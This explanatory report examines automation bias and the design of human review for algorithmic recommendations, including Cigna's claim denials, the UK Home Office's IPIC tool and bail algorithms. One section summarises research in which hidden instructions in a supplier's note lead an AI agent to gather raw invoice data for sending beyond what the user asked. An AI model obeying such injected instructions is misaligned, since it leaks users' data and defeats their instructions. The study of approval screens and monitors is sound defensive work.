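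The highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything needed to test the answer. A list of the factors behind a risk score does not, since the score may be wrong even if every factor is accurate. This may be why Butz and colleagues at LMU Munich found a different pattern in an experiment with 200 people. Their explanations, which showed the features that had influenced the AI's prediction, reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the effect disappeared as decisions became harder. On an easy case, a list of features might remind people of something they can judge for themselves, but on a hard case they still have to do nearly all the checking. If so, the amount of checking an explanation saves matters more than the difficulty of the task.

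### Raising the cost of skipping or lowering the cost of looking

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work by making it more costly to rely on the machine. An evidence gate does the same, while a better layout makes checking cheaper. A simple formula, which goes a little further than their account, helps to compare the two. As before, *a* is the share of recommendations that are right and *k* is the chance that a reviewer who examines a wrong one rejects it. Write *v* for what catching an error is worth to the reviewer, measured in minutes of their own time, and *t* for the minutes a check takes. If accepting takes no time, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer when

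(1 − *a*) × *k* × *v* > *t*

Now add a gate that takes *s* minutes to get through without reading. If its steps are ones that a careful reviewer would take anyway, such as opening documents, the check still takes *t* minutes in all, and reading adds only the difference:

(1 − *a*) × *k* × *v* > *t* − *s*

Requiring reviewers to complete an unrelated step, such as typing a code, adds the same work whether or not they read the evidence. It takes time without making reading more attractive.

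Suppose the benefits software is right in 90% of claims, an official who checks catches half of its errors, and catching an error is worth 20 minutes of the official's time. Each check is then worth one minute of that time (0.1 × 0.5 × 20).

| Design | Time to check | Time to skip | Does the official check? | Hours per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 3 minutes | 0 | No | 0 |
| Quick gate | 3 minutes | 1 minute | No | 17 |
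| Slow gate | 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Yes | 50 |
| Better layout | 45 seconds | 0 | Yes | 12.5 |

The quick gate is the worst of these because it takes 17 hours and catches nothing. The better layout might put the declared income next to the matching line of the bank statement, with a link to each page. Officials then check every claim in a quarter of the time the slow gate takes. Real officials do not calculate like this, and many check because they think they should, but the example shows how a gate that is easy to click through can use up time without catching anything.

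The official also has less incentive to check as the software improves. If the software were right in 95% of claims, a check would be worth only 30 seconds of the official's time, and it would take longer than that even with the better layout.

A check has to be worth the effort to the reviewer. Jarmak's requirement that verification take less effort than uncritical acceptance is too strict, because accepting usually takes one click and almost no check could be easier. Jarmak's more useful practical advice is to start with the claims that would do the most harm if false and show the reviewer something that could disprove each one. For instance, if an agent changes how a program retries a failed request, a paragraph about why the change is sensible gives the reviewer little to test. Showing the maximum number of attempts and a test that simulates repeated failure lets the reviewer check that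 the retries stop.

A quick check can also miss more errors. The comparison in the table assumes that the official catches half of the errors under every design, but a layout that shows two selected figures hides any error elsewhere in the file. A row of passed tests may also encourage approval when the problem is in something nobody tested. A layout designed for quick checking suits cases where errors show up in a few predictable places. When the software is likely to have overlooked something, a gate that makes the reviewer go through the whole file is better, provided the reviewer has time to read it.

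### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents make checking harder because the evidence about one action may be spread over many earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't see the problem from the request alone.

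Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of them legitimate and half in breach of the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four approval screens. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second gave its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth held the same facts as the log but organized them by consequence. For example, it showed just above the buttons that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor, with links to the steps that showed this. It did not indicate whether the action was allowed.

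| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. People who saw only the short description could not have known that some requests were unsafe, so their mistakes were not automation bias in the sense Jovchevski and colleagues use.

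Comparing the last two screens isolates the effect of organization. The rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen after adjustment, but this could be chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 higher). The rate of legitimate approvals was 1.7 points lower after adjustment, which is equally uncertain. People decided about five seconds faster, though the interval only just excludes zero, and the workload was about the same. The results fit the idea that making evidence easier to check improves review, but 20 people per screen are too few to establish it.

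The consequence screen did no better when a violation depended on a link through several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to convey a long chain of events, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than would be expected in ordinary use. If 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and error rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals and block about 58 more legitimate requests. That is worthwhile if an unsafe approval is at least 19 times as harmful as a wrongly refused request, which is plausible for leaked financial records but not for a misfiled document. People would also spend twice as long on each request.

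The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence. In practice, a monitoring program must infer the consequence from the agent's recorded actions, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who receives a confident summary with a missing link may be worse off than one who receives a plain log. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

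Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions automatically when it found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. The number of unsafe actions carried out in 120 malicious runs fell from 52 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Where software can detect violations this reliably, automatic blocking looks like a better safeguard than a person's approval. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving people the cases where the monitor has insufficient evidence, with a clear statement of what is missing.

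### Fifty denials at a time

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna could accept a software recommendation to deny a claim with almost no effort, according to a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The company kept a list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each illness. When a claim did not match the list, software marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

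Company records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

Cigna's incentives, like its screen, encouraged fast sign-off. Each month, doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A former executive who helped design the system said that properly reviewing cheap claims could cost more than paying them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would be contested. The company already had some form of the records that item-by-item sign-off is supposed to produce, but it used them to track speed.

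If the doctors never saw the patient records, as former employees said, automation bias was not the main problem. Locking the button until they opened the records, or asking them a question about the contents, would have changed what they did, but it would also have removed much of the saving the system was built to provide.

The speed also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. A claim that plainly falls outside a policy may need little review, and the reporting gives no error rate. It does describe a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, calling it medically unnecessary. After two refusals, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

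Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a patients' lawsuit, the company said its doctors approved denials after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information. It also disputed the 1.2-second figure. Even on Cigna's account, the doctors worked mainly from a summary of the claim.

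After the report, a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents, and several state and federal regulators looked into the practice, ProPublica reported later in 2023. The patients' lawsuit began in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, but let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. The plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News. The ruling settled only whether the case could continue, and the court has not yet decided what the doctors did.

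On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

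## Making it as easy to override as to accept

Even when a reviewer has read the file and found a mistake, the screen may make overriding the recommendation harder than accepting it. Balanced controls are accept and override options that match in prominence, effort, required reasons and consequences. They should help reviewers who doubt a recommendation but accept it because that is easier or safer. They can't help a reviewer who never noticed the mistake. They also make it as easy to override a correct recommendation as to accept it, which matters when the machine is right more often than the reviewer.

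### How the options can differ

Suppose the benefits software has recommended refusing a claim. The screen, and the office around it, could favour accepting that recommendation in seven ways.

| Difference | Unbalanced version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Size and colour | Large green "Accept" button, small grey "Other options" link | "Refuse" and "Pay" buttons of the same size and colour |
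| Preselection | "Refuse" already ticked | Nothing ticked |
| Number of clicks | One to accept, four to override | Two for either |
| Required reasons | 50 words for an override, none for an acceptance | The same rule for both |
| Supervisor's consent | Needed for every override | Needed for neither, or for a random sample of both |
| Reversibility | The official can undo an acceptance until the end of the day, but not an override | The official can undo either until the end of the day |
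| Blame | A monthly report lists each official's overrides that went wrong | The report lists all decisions that went wrong |

The balanced buttons are labelled with the two possible decisions on the claim, because labels such as "accept" and "override" would remind the official on every claim that one choice goes against the system.

A small grey override link is easy to spot, but a designer who looks only at the screen will miss other obstacles, such as a supervisor who queries every override. Designers also can't make all consequences equal. If an AI agent asks to delete a folder that has no backup, a programmer who refuses can still approve the request later, but one who approves can't get the folder back. It would be a mistake to make approval as casual as refusal in that case. A designer can still remove needless differences, such as an "always allow" button with no "always refuse"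 beside it, which makes a programmer who refuses answer the same question repeatedly.

### Defaults, effort and exposure

If "refuse" is already ticked on the screen, an official who changes nothing refuses the claim. Some officials will leave the tick because they are busy, and others may take it as a sign of what the office wants.

Extra effort can stop even an official who has concluded that the machine is wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple model of the choice. Write *p* for the chance that the reviewer's own answer is right, *q* for the chance that the machine's answer is right, *S* for how much being right instead of wrong is worth to the reviewer, and *e* for the extra effort of not accepting. A reviewer who weighs only these things overrides when

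(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *e*

The paper has in mind the effort of working out an answer, but the same reasoning applies to filling in a form. A benefit claim has only two possible answers, so *q* = 1 − *p* and the condition becomes

*p* > 0.5 + *e* / (2*S*)

Suppose being right is worth 20 minutes of the official's time. If overriding takes 10 minutes longer than accepting, the official will override only when more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong. If the machine recommends refusing a family's claim, an official who is 70% sure that the family qualifies will still refuse it. The threshold falls to 55% if overriding takes only two minutes longer, and to 50% if both options take equal effort. Only the difference in effort matters, so requiring a long form for both options would also set the threshold at 50%, but it would waste time.

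A required reason also exposes officials who override to criticism that those who accept avoid, because it gives a supervisor a signed argument to pick apart. Doctors who risk being flagged for prescribing against NarxCare's recommendations face a similar imbalance, however their screen is designed.

### Borrowed evidence: cookie banners and antibiotics

Very little of the evidence on balanced controls comes from people reviewing AI recommendations, and none of the experiments below randomly assigned reviewers to an easy or a hard override. The clearest tests of preselection and extra clicks come from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. The clearest test of requiring people to give reasons comes from antibiotic prescribing.

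Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent banners on 680 popular websites in the United Kingdom. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept everything. The researchers also had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they normally visited, showing each person every notice design four times. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

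About 93% of the interactions took place entirely on the first page, so few people would have reached a refusal option one click away. Consent was about the same whether the notice blocked the page or appeared as a banner, but it fell by 8 to 20 points when the first page also offered more detailed choices. The researchers did not vary the size or colour of the buttons separately, so their results don't show how much those matter.

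Preselection had an even larger effect in an experiment by Utz and colleagues. Nouwens and colleagues report that acceptance there rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already ticked. Probably few visitors changed the boxes in either version. In the browser-extension experiment, people left the detailed settings unchanged 103 of the 124 times they submitted them.

An office should probably expect smaller effects than these. A website visitor wants to read the page and has no duty to think about the notice, whereas an official's job is to decide the claim. A cookie banner also has no correct answer, so the experiments show that people's choices changed but not that they made more mistakes.

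The prescribing trial ran in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, where researchers randomly assigned 248 clinicians to receive up to three measures for 18 months. One measure prompted clinicians to type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed antibiotics for a respiratory infection. The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions for conditions that the drugs don't help, such as flu and acute bronchitis.

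With the prompt, antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% of these visits to 5.2%. In the control practices, it also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, none of the same three measures had a significant effect on these prescriptions. The overall rate in the pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, which made the effect of any single measure hard to detect.

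The effect partly wore off after the prompt was removed. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates 12 months after the trial ended, using slightly higher starting figures than the original analysis. The rate among clinicians who had used the prompt rose back from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate at control clinics fell from 14% to 12%. This suggests the prompt worked mainly by making clinicians account for each prescription, and less by permanently changing their habits.

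People who have to justify an option seem to choose it less often. In the trial this was an improvement, because the researchers knew that antibiotics were wrong for those conditions. A benefits office doesn't know in advance which overrides are wrong, and making officials fill in a form for every override may deter the correct ones too.

### Direct evidence from AI review

Tao and colleagues came closest to a direct test in a data science course, where requiring students to write reasons reduced overreliance. Students had to justify both acceptances and rejections, so the experiment is evidence for asking about both. No group had to justify only rejections, so the experiment can't show how much harm that rule does.

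The same experiment also tested the number of clicks. A third group, of 62 students, first chose whether to accept all eight suggestions, reject them all or accept some. About 32% accepted all eight, compared with 31% of the students who decided on each suggestion separately and 16% of those who also wrote reasons. Requiring a click for each suggestion therefore made no visible difference to how many students accepted everything, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The result may differ from that for the cookie banners because all three options were visible on the students' screen, and accepting only some suggestions merely took longer.

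De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Software gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. When it rated the risk that a child would end up in care at 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

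For a time, a fault made the software read some family records as zeros, so workers saw wrong scores. The errors were mostly small, but they gave the researchers a rare chance to see how professionals handle bad recommendations in real cases. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the phone call and could look up the family's records themselves, which may be how they noticed the errors. The study shows that people still override recommendations when they need approval to do so. But it had no comparison group without the approval rule, so it can't show how many good overrides the rule prevented.

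*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports a much larger effect, but it isn't evidence about people because its "psychologists" were programs. Acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments rose by 22.9 percentage points when overriding required an extra confirmation and accepting took one click. The programs made 480,000 simulated decisions from 276 recorded interviews. Each program assigned a probability to accepting, raising or lowering the assessment, then picked one at random. With the confirmation step switched on, the code changed any override whose probability was below a set threshold into an acceptance.

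The result follows from that rule. Suppose a program accepts with probability 0.5, lowers the assessment with probability 0.3 and raises it with probability 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 turns every "raise" into an acceptance, so acceptance goes from 50% to 70%. With a threshold of 0.35, acceptance goes to 100%. Cenacchi and colleagues also report that decisions with the extra step took well under a fifth of a second, which is the speed of the software. Their simulator may help find faults in a screen before real clinicians try it, but it can't predict how much a confirmation step would change clinicians' choices.

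### Blame and cover

Kentucky's bail courts show how a recommendation can change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. The defendants had the same risk scores, so the scores can't explain a difference in decisions. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

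Albright argues that the recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation as a defence only if they followed it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the court system wanted. Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

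Elections seem to make judges want more protection from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but this returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little, so the extra scrutiny judges faced does not seem to have led them to use the algorithm better.

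Scrutiny can also make people less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people to classify 50 blurred images. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The review didn't affect their pay, but this group used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half and was 2.7 points less accurate.

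People therefore seem to avoid whichever choice someone will examine. Reviewing only overrides will probably increase overreliance, and reviewing only acceptances may increase underreliance. A balanced office would hold reviewers equally responsible for wrong acceptances and wrong overrides. That may be harder than matching two buttons, because a manager who has bought the software may not want to hear that officials should have ignored it.

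### Choosing which decisions need reasons

Designers can treat accepting and overriding equally by asking for no reasons, asking for a reason with every decision, or asking for reasons in a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations. The benefits official described earlier accepts 915 recommendations per 1,000 claims and overrides 85. If writing a reason takes one minute, the three rules compare as follows.

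| Rule | Reasons written | Time per 1,000 claims | Extra effort of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 85 | 1.4 hours | 1 minute |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 0 |
| Random 10% of each | 100 | 1.7 hours | 0 on average |

Requiring reasons only for overrides takes little work, which is probably why it appeals to managers. It also pushes reviewers to accept the machine's recommendation in every close case. Requiring no reasons at all removes that pressure, but the office then learns nothing from the overrides, and a claimant who appeals may find no explanation in the file.

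Asking for a reason with every decision worked in the classroom, but it takes more time. Excluding students who accepted every suggestion, the median time spent on the eight suggestions was 297 seconds for those who wrote reasons and 121 seconds for those who didn't, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion.

Students' reasons for accepting flawed suggestions included "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's own argument. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary". Naming the page of the file that decides the claim would be quicker than writing a reason.

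Asking for reasons on only a sample of claims saves time. The software should pick the claims at random, regardless of the decision, and ask for the reason only after the official has decided, so that the official can't avoid the question by changing the decision. A 10% sample would produce only eight or nine override reasons per 1,000 claims, too few to learn much about the software from them. Asking about every override and 10% of acceptances would produce more, but it would bring back most of the imbalance, because giving reasons would add a minute to every override and an average of six seconds to each acceptance.

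Having reviewers pick a reason from a short menu for every decision may be a better compromise. At five seconds each, 1,000 choices take 1.4 hours, about as long as writing reasons for overrides only. The office can still ask for written explanations in a random sample of cases. None of these experiments tested a menu or a random sample, so it is unclear whether either would reduce overreliance as much as requiring a written reason for every decision.

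### Learning from overrides

A menu of override reasons is useful only if the office responds differently to different answers. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides doctors' overrides into five types by the source of the disagreement. Its examples concern heart failure and other chronic diseases, but the types also apply to benefit claims.

| Type | Example in the benefits office | What to change |
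|---|---|---|
| Context | The claimant has explained on the phone that the £400 is a loan | Give the software that information |
| Judgment | The official reads the same documents differently | Use the disagreement to correct the software |
| Workflow | The official agrees but has no time to finish the case today | Nothing, and leave it out of the training data |
| Protocol | An office rule requires an interview before this kind of refusal | Teach the software the rule |
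| Capability | The official has never handled self-employed income and passes the claim on | Train or support the official |

Software that learns from overrides can get worse if it doesn't separate these types. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 doctors reject a recommended heart drug because they have never started a patient on it. A system that counts these rejections as evidence against the drug will stop recommending it, although the recommendation was right and the doctors needed help. They call this "suppression bias". Acceptances can also mislead, because a doctor who accepts 95% of recommendations provides almost no information about whether any particular one is good. This is another reason to collect explanations for both kinds of decision.

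Singh and colleagues also point out that doctors don't label their overrides this way, so the software would have to infer the type from patterns. A menu would supply labels, but officials would not always choose them honestly. Few will tick "I don't know how to handle this" under their own name, particularly if a supervisor reads the answers. The framework came out of work with a medical practice, but Singh and colleagues have not yet published results showing that it improves recommendations.

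Reviewers would provide more information if they could change a recommendation instead of only rejecting it. An official who changes a payment's start date from January to March shows what was wrong with the recommendation without having to write an explanation. Changing a recommendation has to be as easy as accepting or rejecting it, or officials will choose whichever of those two is easier to reach.

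### The case for harder overrides

However, in some settings most overrides are bad. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. Nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed new statistical methods to compare the judges with the algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If nearly every reviewer is like that, making overrides easy makes mistakes more likely.

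According to Almog's summary of a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, hiring managers often overruled an algorithm's recommendations because of personal bias rather than useful knowledge about the applicant. *Man and machine* (2026) describes laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

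People also do not always need help to override. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), Kentucky's median judge overrode the presumption of release without money bail for about two thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm rated low or moderate risk. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. This is compatible with Albright's finding, since a recommendation can sway judges in marginal cases even if they reject it in many others.

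With yes-or-no decisions, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. In the benefits example, 40 of the official's 85 overrides correct the machine and 45 replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the office makes overriding harder, the result depends on which overrides the official stops making.

| Effect of the harder override | Right overrides left | Wrong overrides left | Total errors |
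|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Removes 40% of each kind | 24 | 27 | 103 |
| Removes mostly wrong ones | 35 | 15 | 80 |
| Removes mostly right ones | 15 | 30 | 115 |
| Removes all of them | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Extra effort filters out overrides that the reviewer is unsure about or can't be bothered to make. This will remove mostly bad overrides if officials are usually right when they feel sure, but the bad ones will remain if officials are overconfident. It may also block good overrides, because an official who has spent 20 minutes finding a letter that the software missed may have no time left to fill in an override form. Neither the bail study nor the hiring study tested whether extra effort removes bad overrides rather than good ones, so they are better evidence that discretion can lead to worse decisions than that any particular obstacle would help.

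An average also hides differences between people and between cases. If 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, the other 10% did at least as well, and making overrides harder for everyone would hamper them too. In Allegheny County, workers' departures from wrong scores were useful because the workers had information that those scores did not reflect. Almog describes a more recent study, by Grimon and Mills (2025), in which child protection workers did better with an algorithm. They had been trained in what they could add to it, and they knew that it used only the family's background and that only they had the details of the call.

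Accuracy may also not be the only thing the reviewer is supposed to consider. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. Judges often didn't, which limited some of the tool's harms and some of its benefits. A judge who regards youth as a reason for leniency isn't necessarily making a mistake, even if young defendants reoffend more often. But discretion doesn't guarantee fairness, since judges in Virginia also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score.

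An office can respond by treating overrides based on new facts differently from those based on judgment alone. Suppose that in 30 of the official's 85 overrides, the official had a fact that the software lacked, and 25 of those overrides were right. In the other 55, the official read the same facts differently, and 15 were right. The overall success rate is still 47%. If the office keeps only the overrides based on a new fact, total errors fall from 105 to 80, which is 20 fewer than the software would make alone.

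The office could therefore make an override based on a new document as easy as an acceptance, and send overrides without one to a second official. Reviewing those 55 overrides per 1,000 claims would take about nine hours, at 10 minutes each. The office would first have to check a sample of its old overrides to see whether the two kinds occur in similar proportions. It would also have to ask for a link to the document, because officials will soon notice that citing a new document avoids the second opinion.

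## Unequal controls in government systems and the legal rules

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration enforcement action against individuals. Officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals through freedom of information requests. In August 2025 it complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, partly because of this difference.

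### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and does not use machine learning. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes six sets of rules. One helps prepare people for removal from the country, another concerns people who have absconded, and a third selects cases to share with other public bodies. This sharing can affect a person's benefits or healthcare charges. The Home Office has redacted many of the exact recommendations.

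In a removal case, officials see tabs about the person's documents, family, vulnerability and any barriers to removal. The manual also tells them to check the two main casework databases. They then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | One from a menu, with an optional text box |
| Work in other systems | Enter the action in the casework system | Update the records so that IPIC does not recommend the person again |
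| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days |

Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, so accepting is the only choice that doesn't.

The manual's stated purpose for the reasons, finding faults in the rules or the data, is sensible. But when the Home Office evaluated an IPIC pilot, it found that officials picked "not listed" disproportionately often and recommended changing the menu. The removals manual of early 2023 still included "reason not listed". If most officials choose that option, the Home Office learns little from the menu, and rejecting still takes longer.

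The required reason gives officials an incentive to accept, though perhaps a small one. Suppose choosing a reason takes 30 seconds, and accepting and rejecting otherwise take the same effort. By the earlier formula, officials who consider being right worth 20 minutes of effort will reject a recommendation once they are just over 51% sure it is wrong. If a backlog means that being right is worth only two minutes, the threshold rises to 62.5%. So a small obstacle can matter when reviewers have little time or little personal stake in the result.

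Accepting also creates work, because somebody has to enter the action in the casework system. If that takes longer than updating the records after a rejection, an official trying to save effort might prefer to reject. The screen itself favours accepting, but the disclosed documents don't show which choice takes more work overall.

In IPIC, an official has 5 days to change a wrongly accepted removal recommendation and 20 days to change a wrongly rejected one. Privacy International also counts these time limits as a nudge towards accepting. They probably have little influence on the first choice, since a short deadline for undoing an acceptance might even make a careful official hesitate. They mainly affect the correction of mistakes, and the shorter limit applies to the mistake that could do more harm to the person concerned. The Home Office may have chosen that limit to avoid delaying action.

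The limits vary within IPIC. For people who had failed to get status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit, both choices stay open until the next weekly batch arrives. But the manual for these cases tells officials to review the records before changing a decision, and doesn't tell them to do so before making the first one.

### The Home Office's position and the complaint

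In an earlier dispute with Privacy International over the release of documents, the Home Office said it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not by itself cause the action to happen.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* had argued that "punishing targets" and backlogs would lead officials to approve recommendations without much thought. Both accounts could be true, because an office with no target for acceptances can still press its staff to finish cases quickly, as Cigna did with its scorecards.

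In the 2024 decision, the ICO accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and involved no profiling. But the decision was about which documents the Home Office could withhold and did not settle whether IPIC complied with data protection law. Privacy International points to the Home Office's impact assessment, which acknowledged that IPIC involves profiling, with possible legal or similarly significant effects.

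The Home Office has not published IPIC's acceptance rate. Its pilot evaluation mentioned an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems, but the disclosed summary gives no figure. Privacy International presents this as recognition of the risk of rubber-stamping, although the rate would also rise if the new system made better recommendations. The Home Office could probably produce current figures easily, because managers can already generate reports on IPIC activity covering up to six months.

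In its complaint, Privacy International asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in IPIC and a second tool, or to bring both into line with the law. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the Home Office could face a ban. Privacy International's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. In October 2026, another campaign organisation, Open Rights Group, included IPIC in a report on AI in the immigration system. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a summary of a Guardian story.

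The ICO did reprimand the Home Office in November 2026, but over Helios, a separate system for border checks. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes a different obstacle to correcting errors. When Helios started in October 2024, staff could no longer correct wrong records themselves and had no dedicated way to report them. In the first ten days, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that could not change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

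### A review with an option missing

The second tool in the complaint recommended how the Home Office should track people on immigration bail. It could recommend that a person keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker that checks their fingerprint several times a day, but it could not recommend ending the tracking.

Privacy International argues that this made a full review impossible in practice. The training materials told officials to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all, but the tool produced no form for ending tracking. Its standard text also stated that the tool had already considered proportionality. The minimum time on an ankle tag depended on an automated "harm score", and officials could not shorten it even if they thought the score was too high.

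A second layer of checking was also unequal. If an official decided to move someone from an ankle tag to a handheld tracker, a quality check could send the decision back for amendment, but if the official kept the tag, the check apparently led only to a report and feedback. This gave officials who wanted to avoid having a decision returned a reason to keep the tag.

The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it was using the tool in every case. It ended tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International sees this as a sign of poor oversight, but we can't tell how many people officials should have released from tracking without an independent judgment of the cases or the rate for reviews done without the tool.

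The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was not enough evidence that it saved effort. But a Home Office letter from May 2024 referred to a recommendation from an automated tool in one person's tracking review. Privacy International takes this as evidence that the Home Office was still using the tool.

### Poland's job centres

A clearer figure for how often officials changed a computer's result comes from Poland, where job centres used software from 2014 to divide unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software used these and other details to assign a profile. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could receive, and people in the third profile could get much less than those in the second.

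Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system. The reported reasons were lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

Of the three problems, only the belief in the computer's objectivity is clearly automation bias, and each needs a different remedy. A bigger override button would do little for clerks who lack time or fear their supervisors. The first group needs smaller caseloads, and the second needs to know that a reasonable override won't count against them.

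The figure may also miss some disagreements. A clerk who expected an unsuitable result could have changed an answer before the software calculated the profile, and this would not have counted as an override. A low override rate also does not by itself show that the profiles were wrong.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and Poland abolished it in 2019. The Tribunal objected that the government had set out the profiling rules in a regulation when they should have been in a statute. It did not decide whether the clerks' review was good enough.

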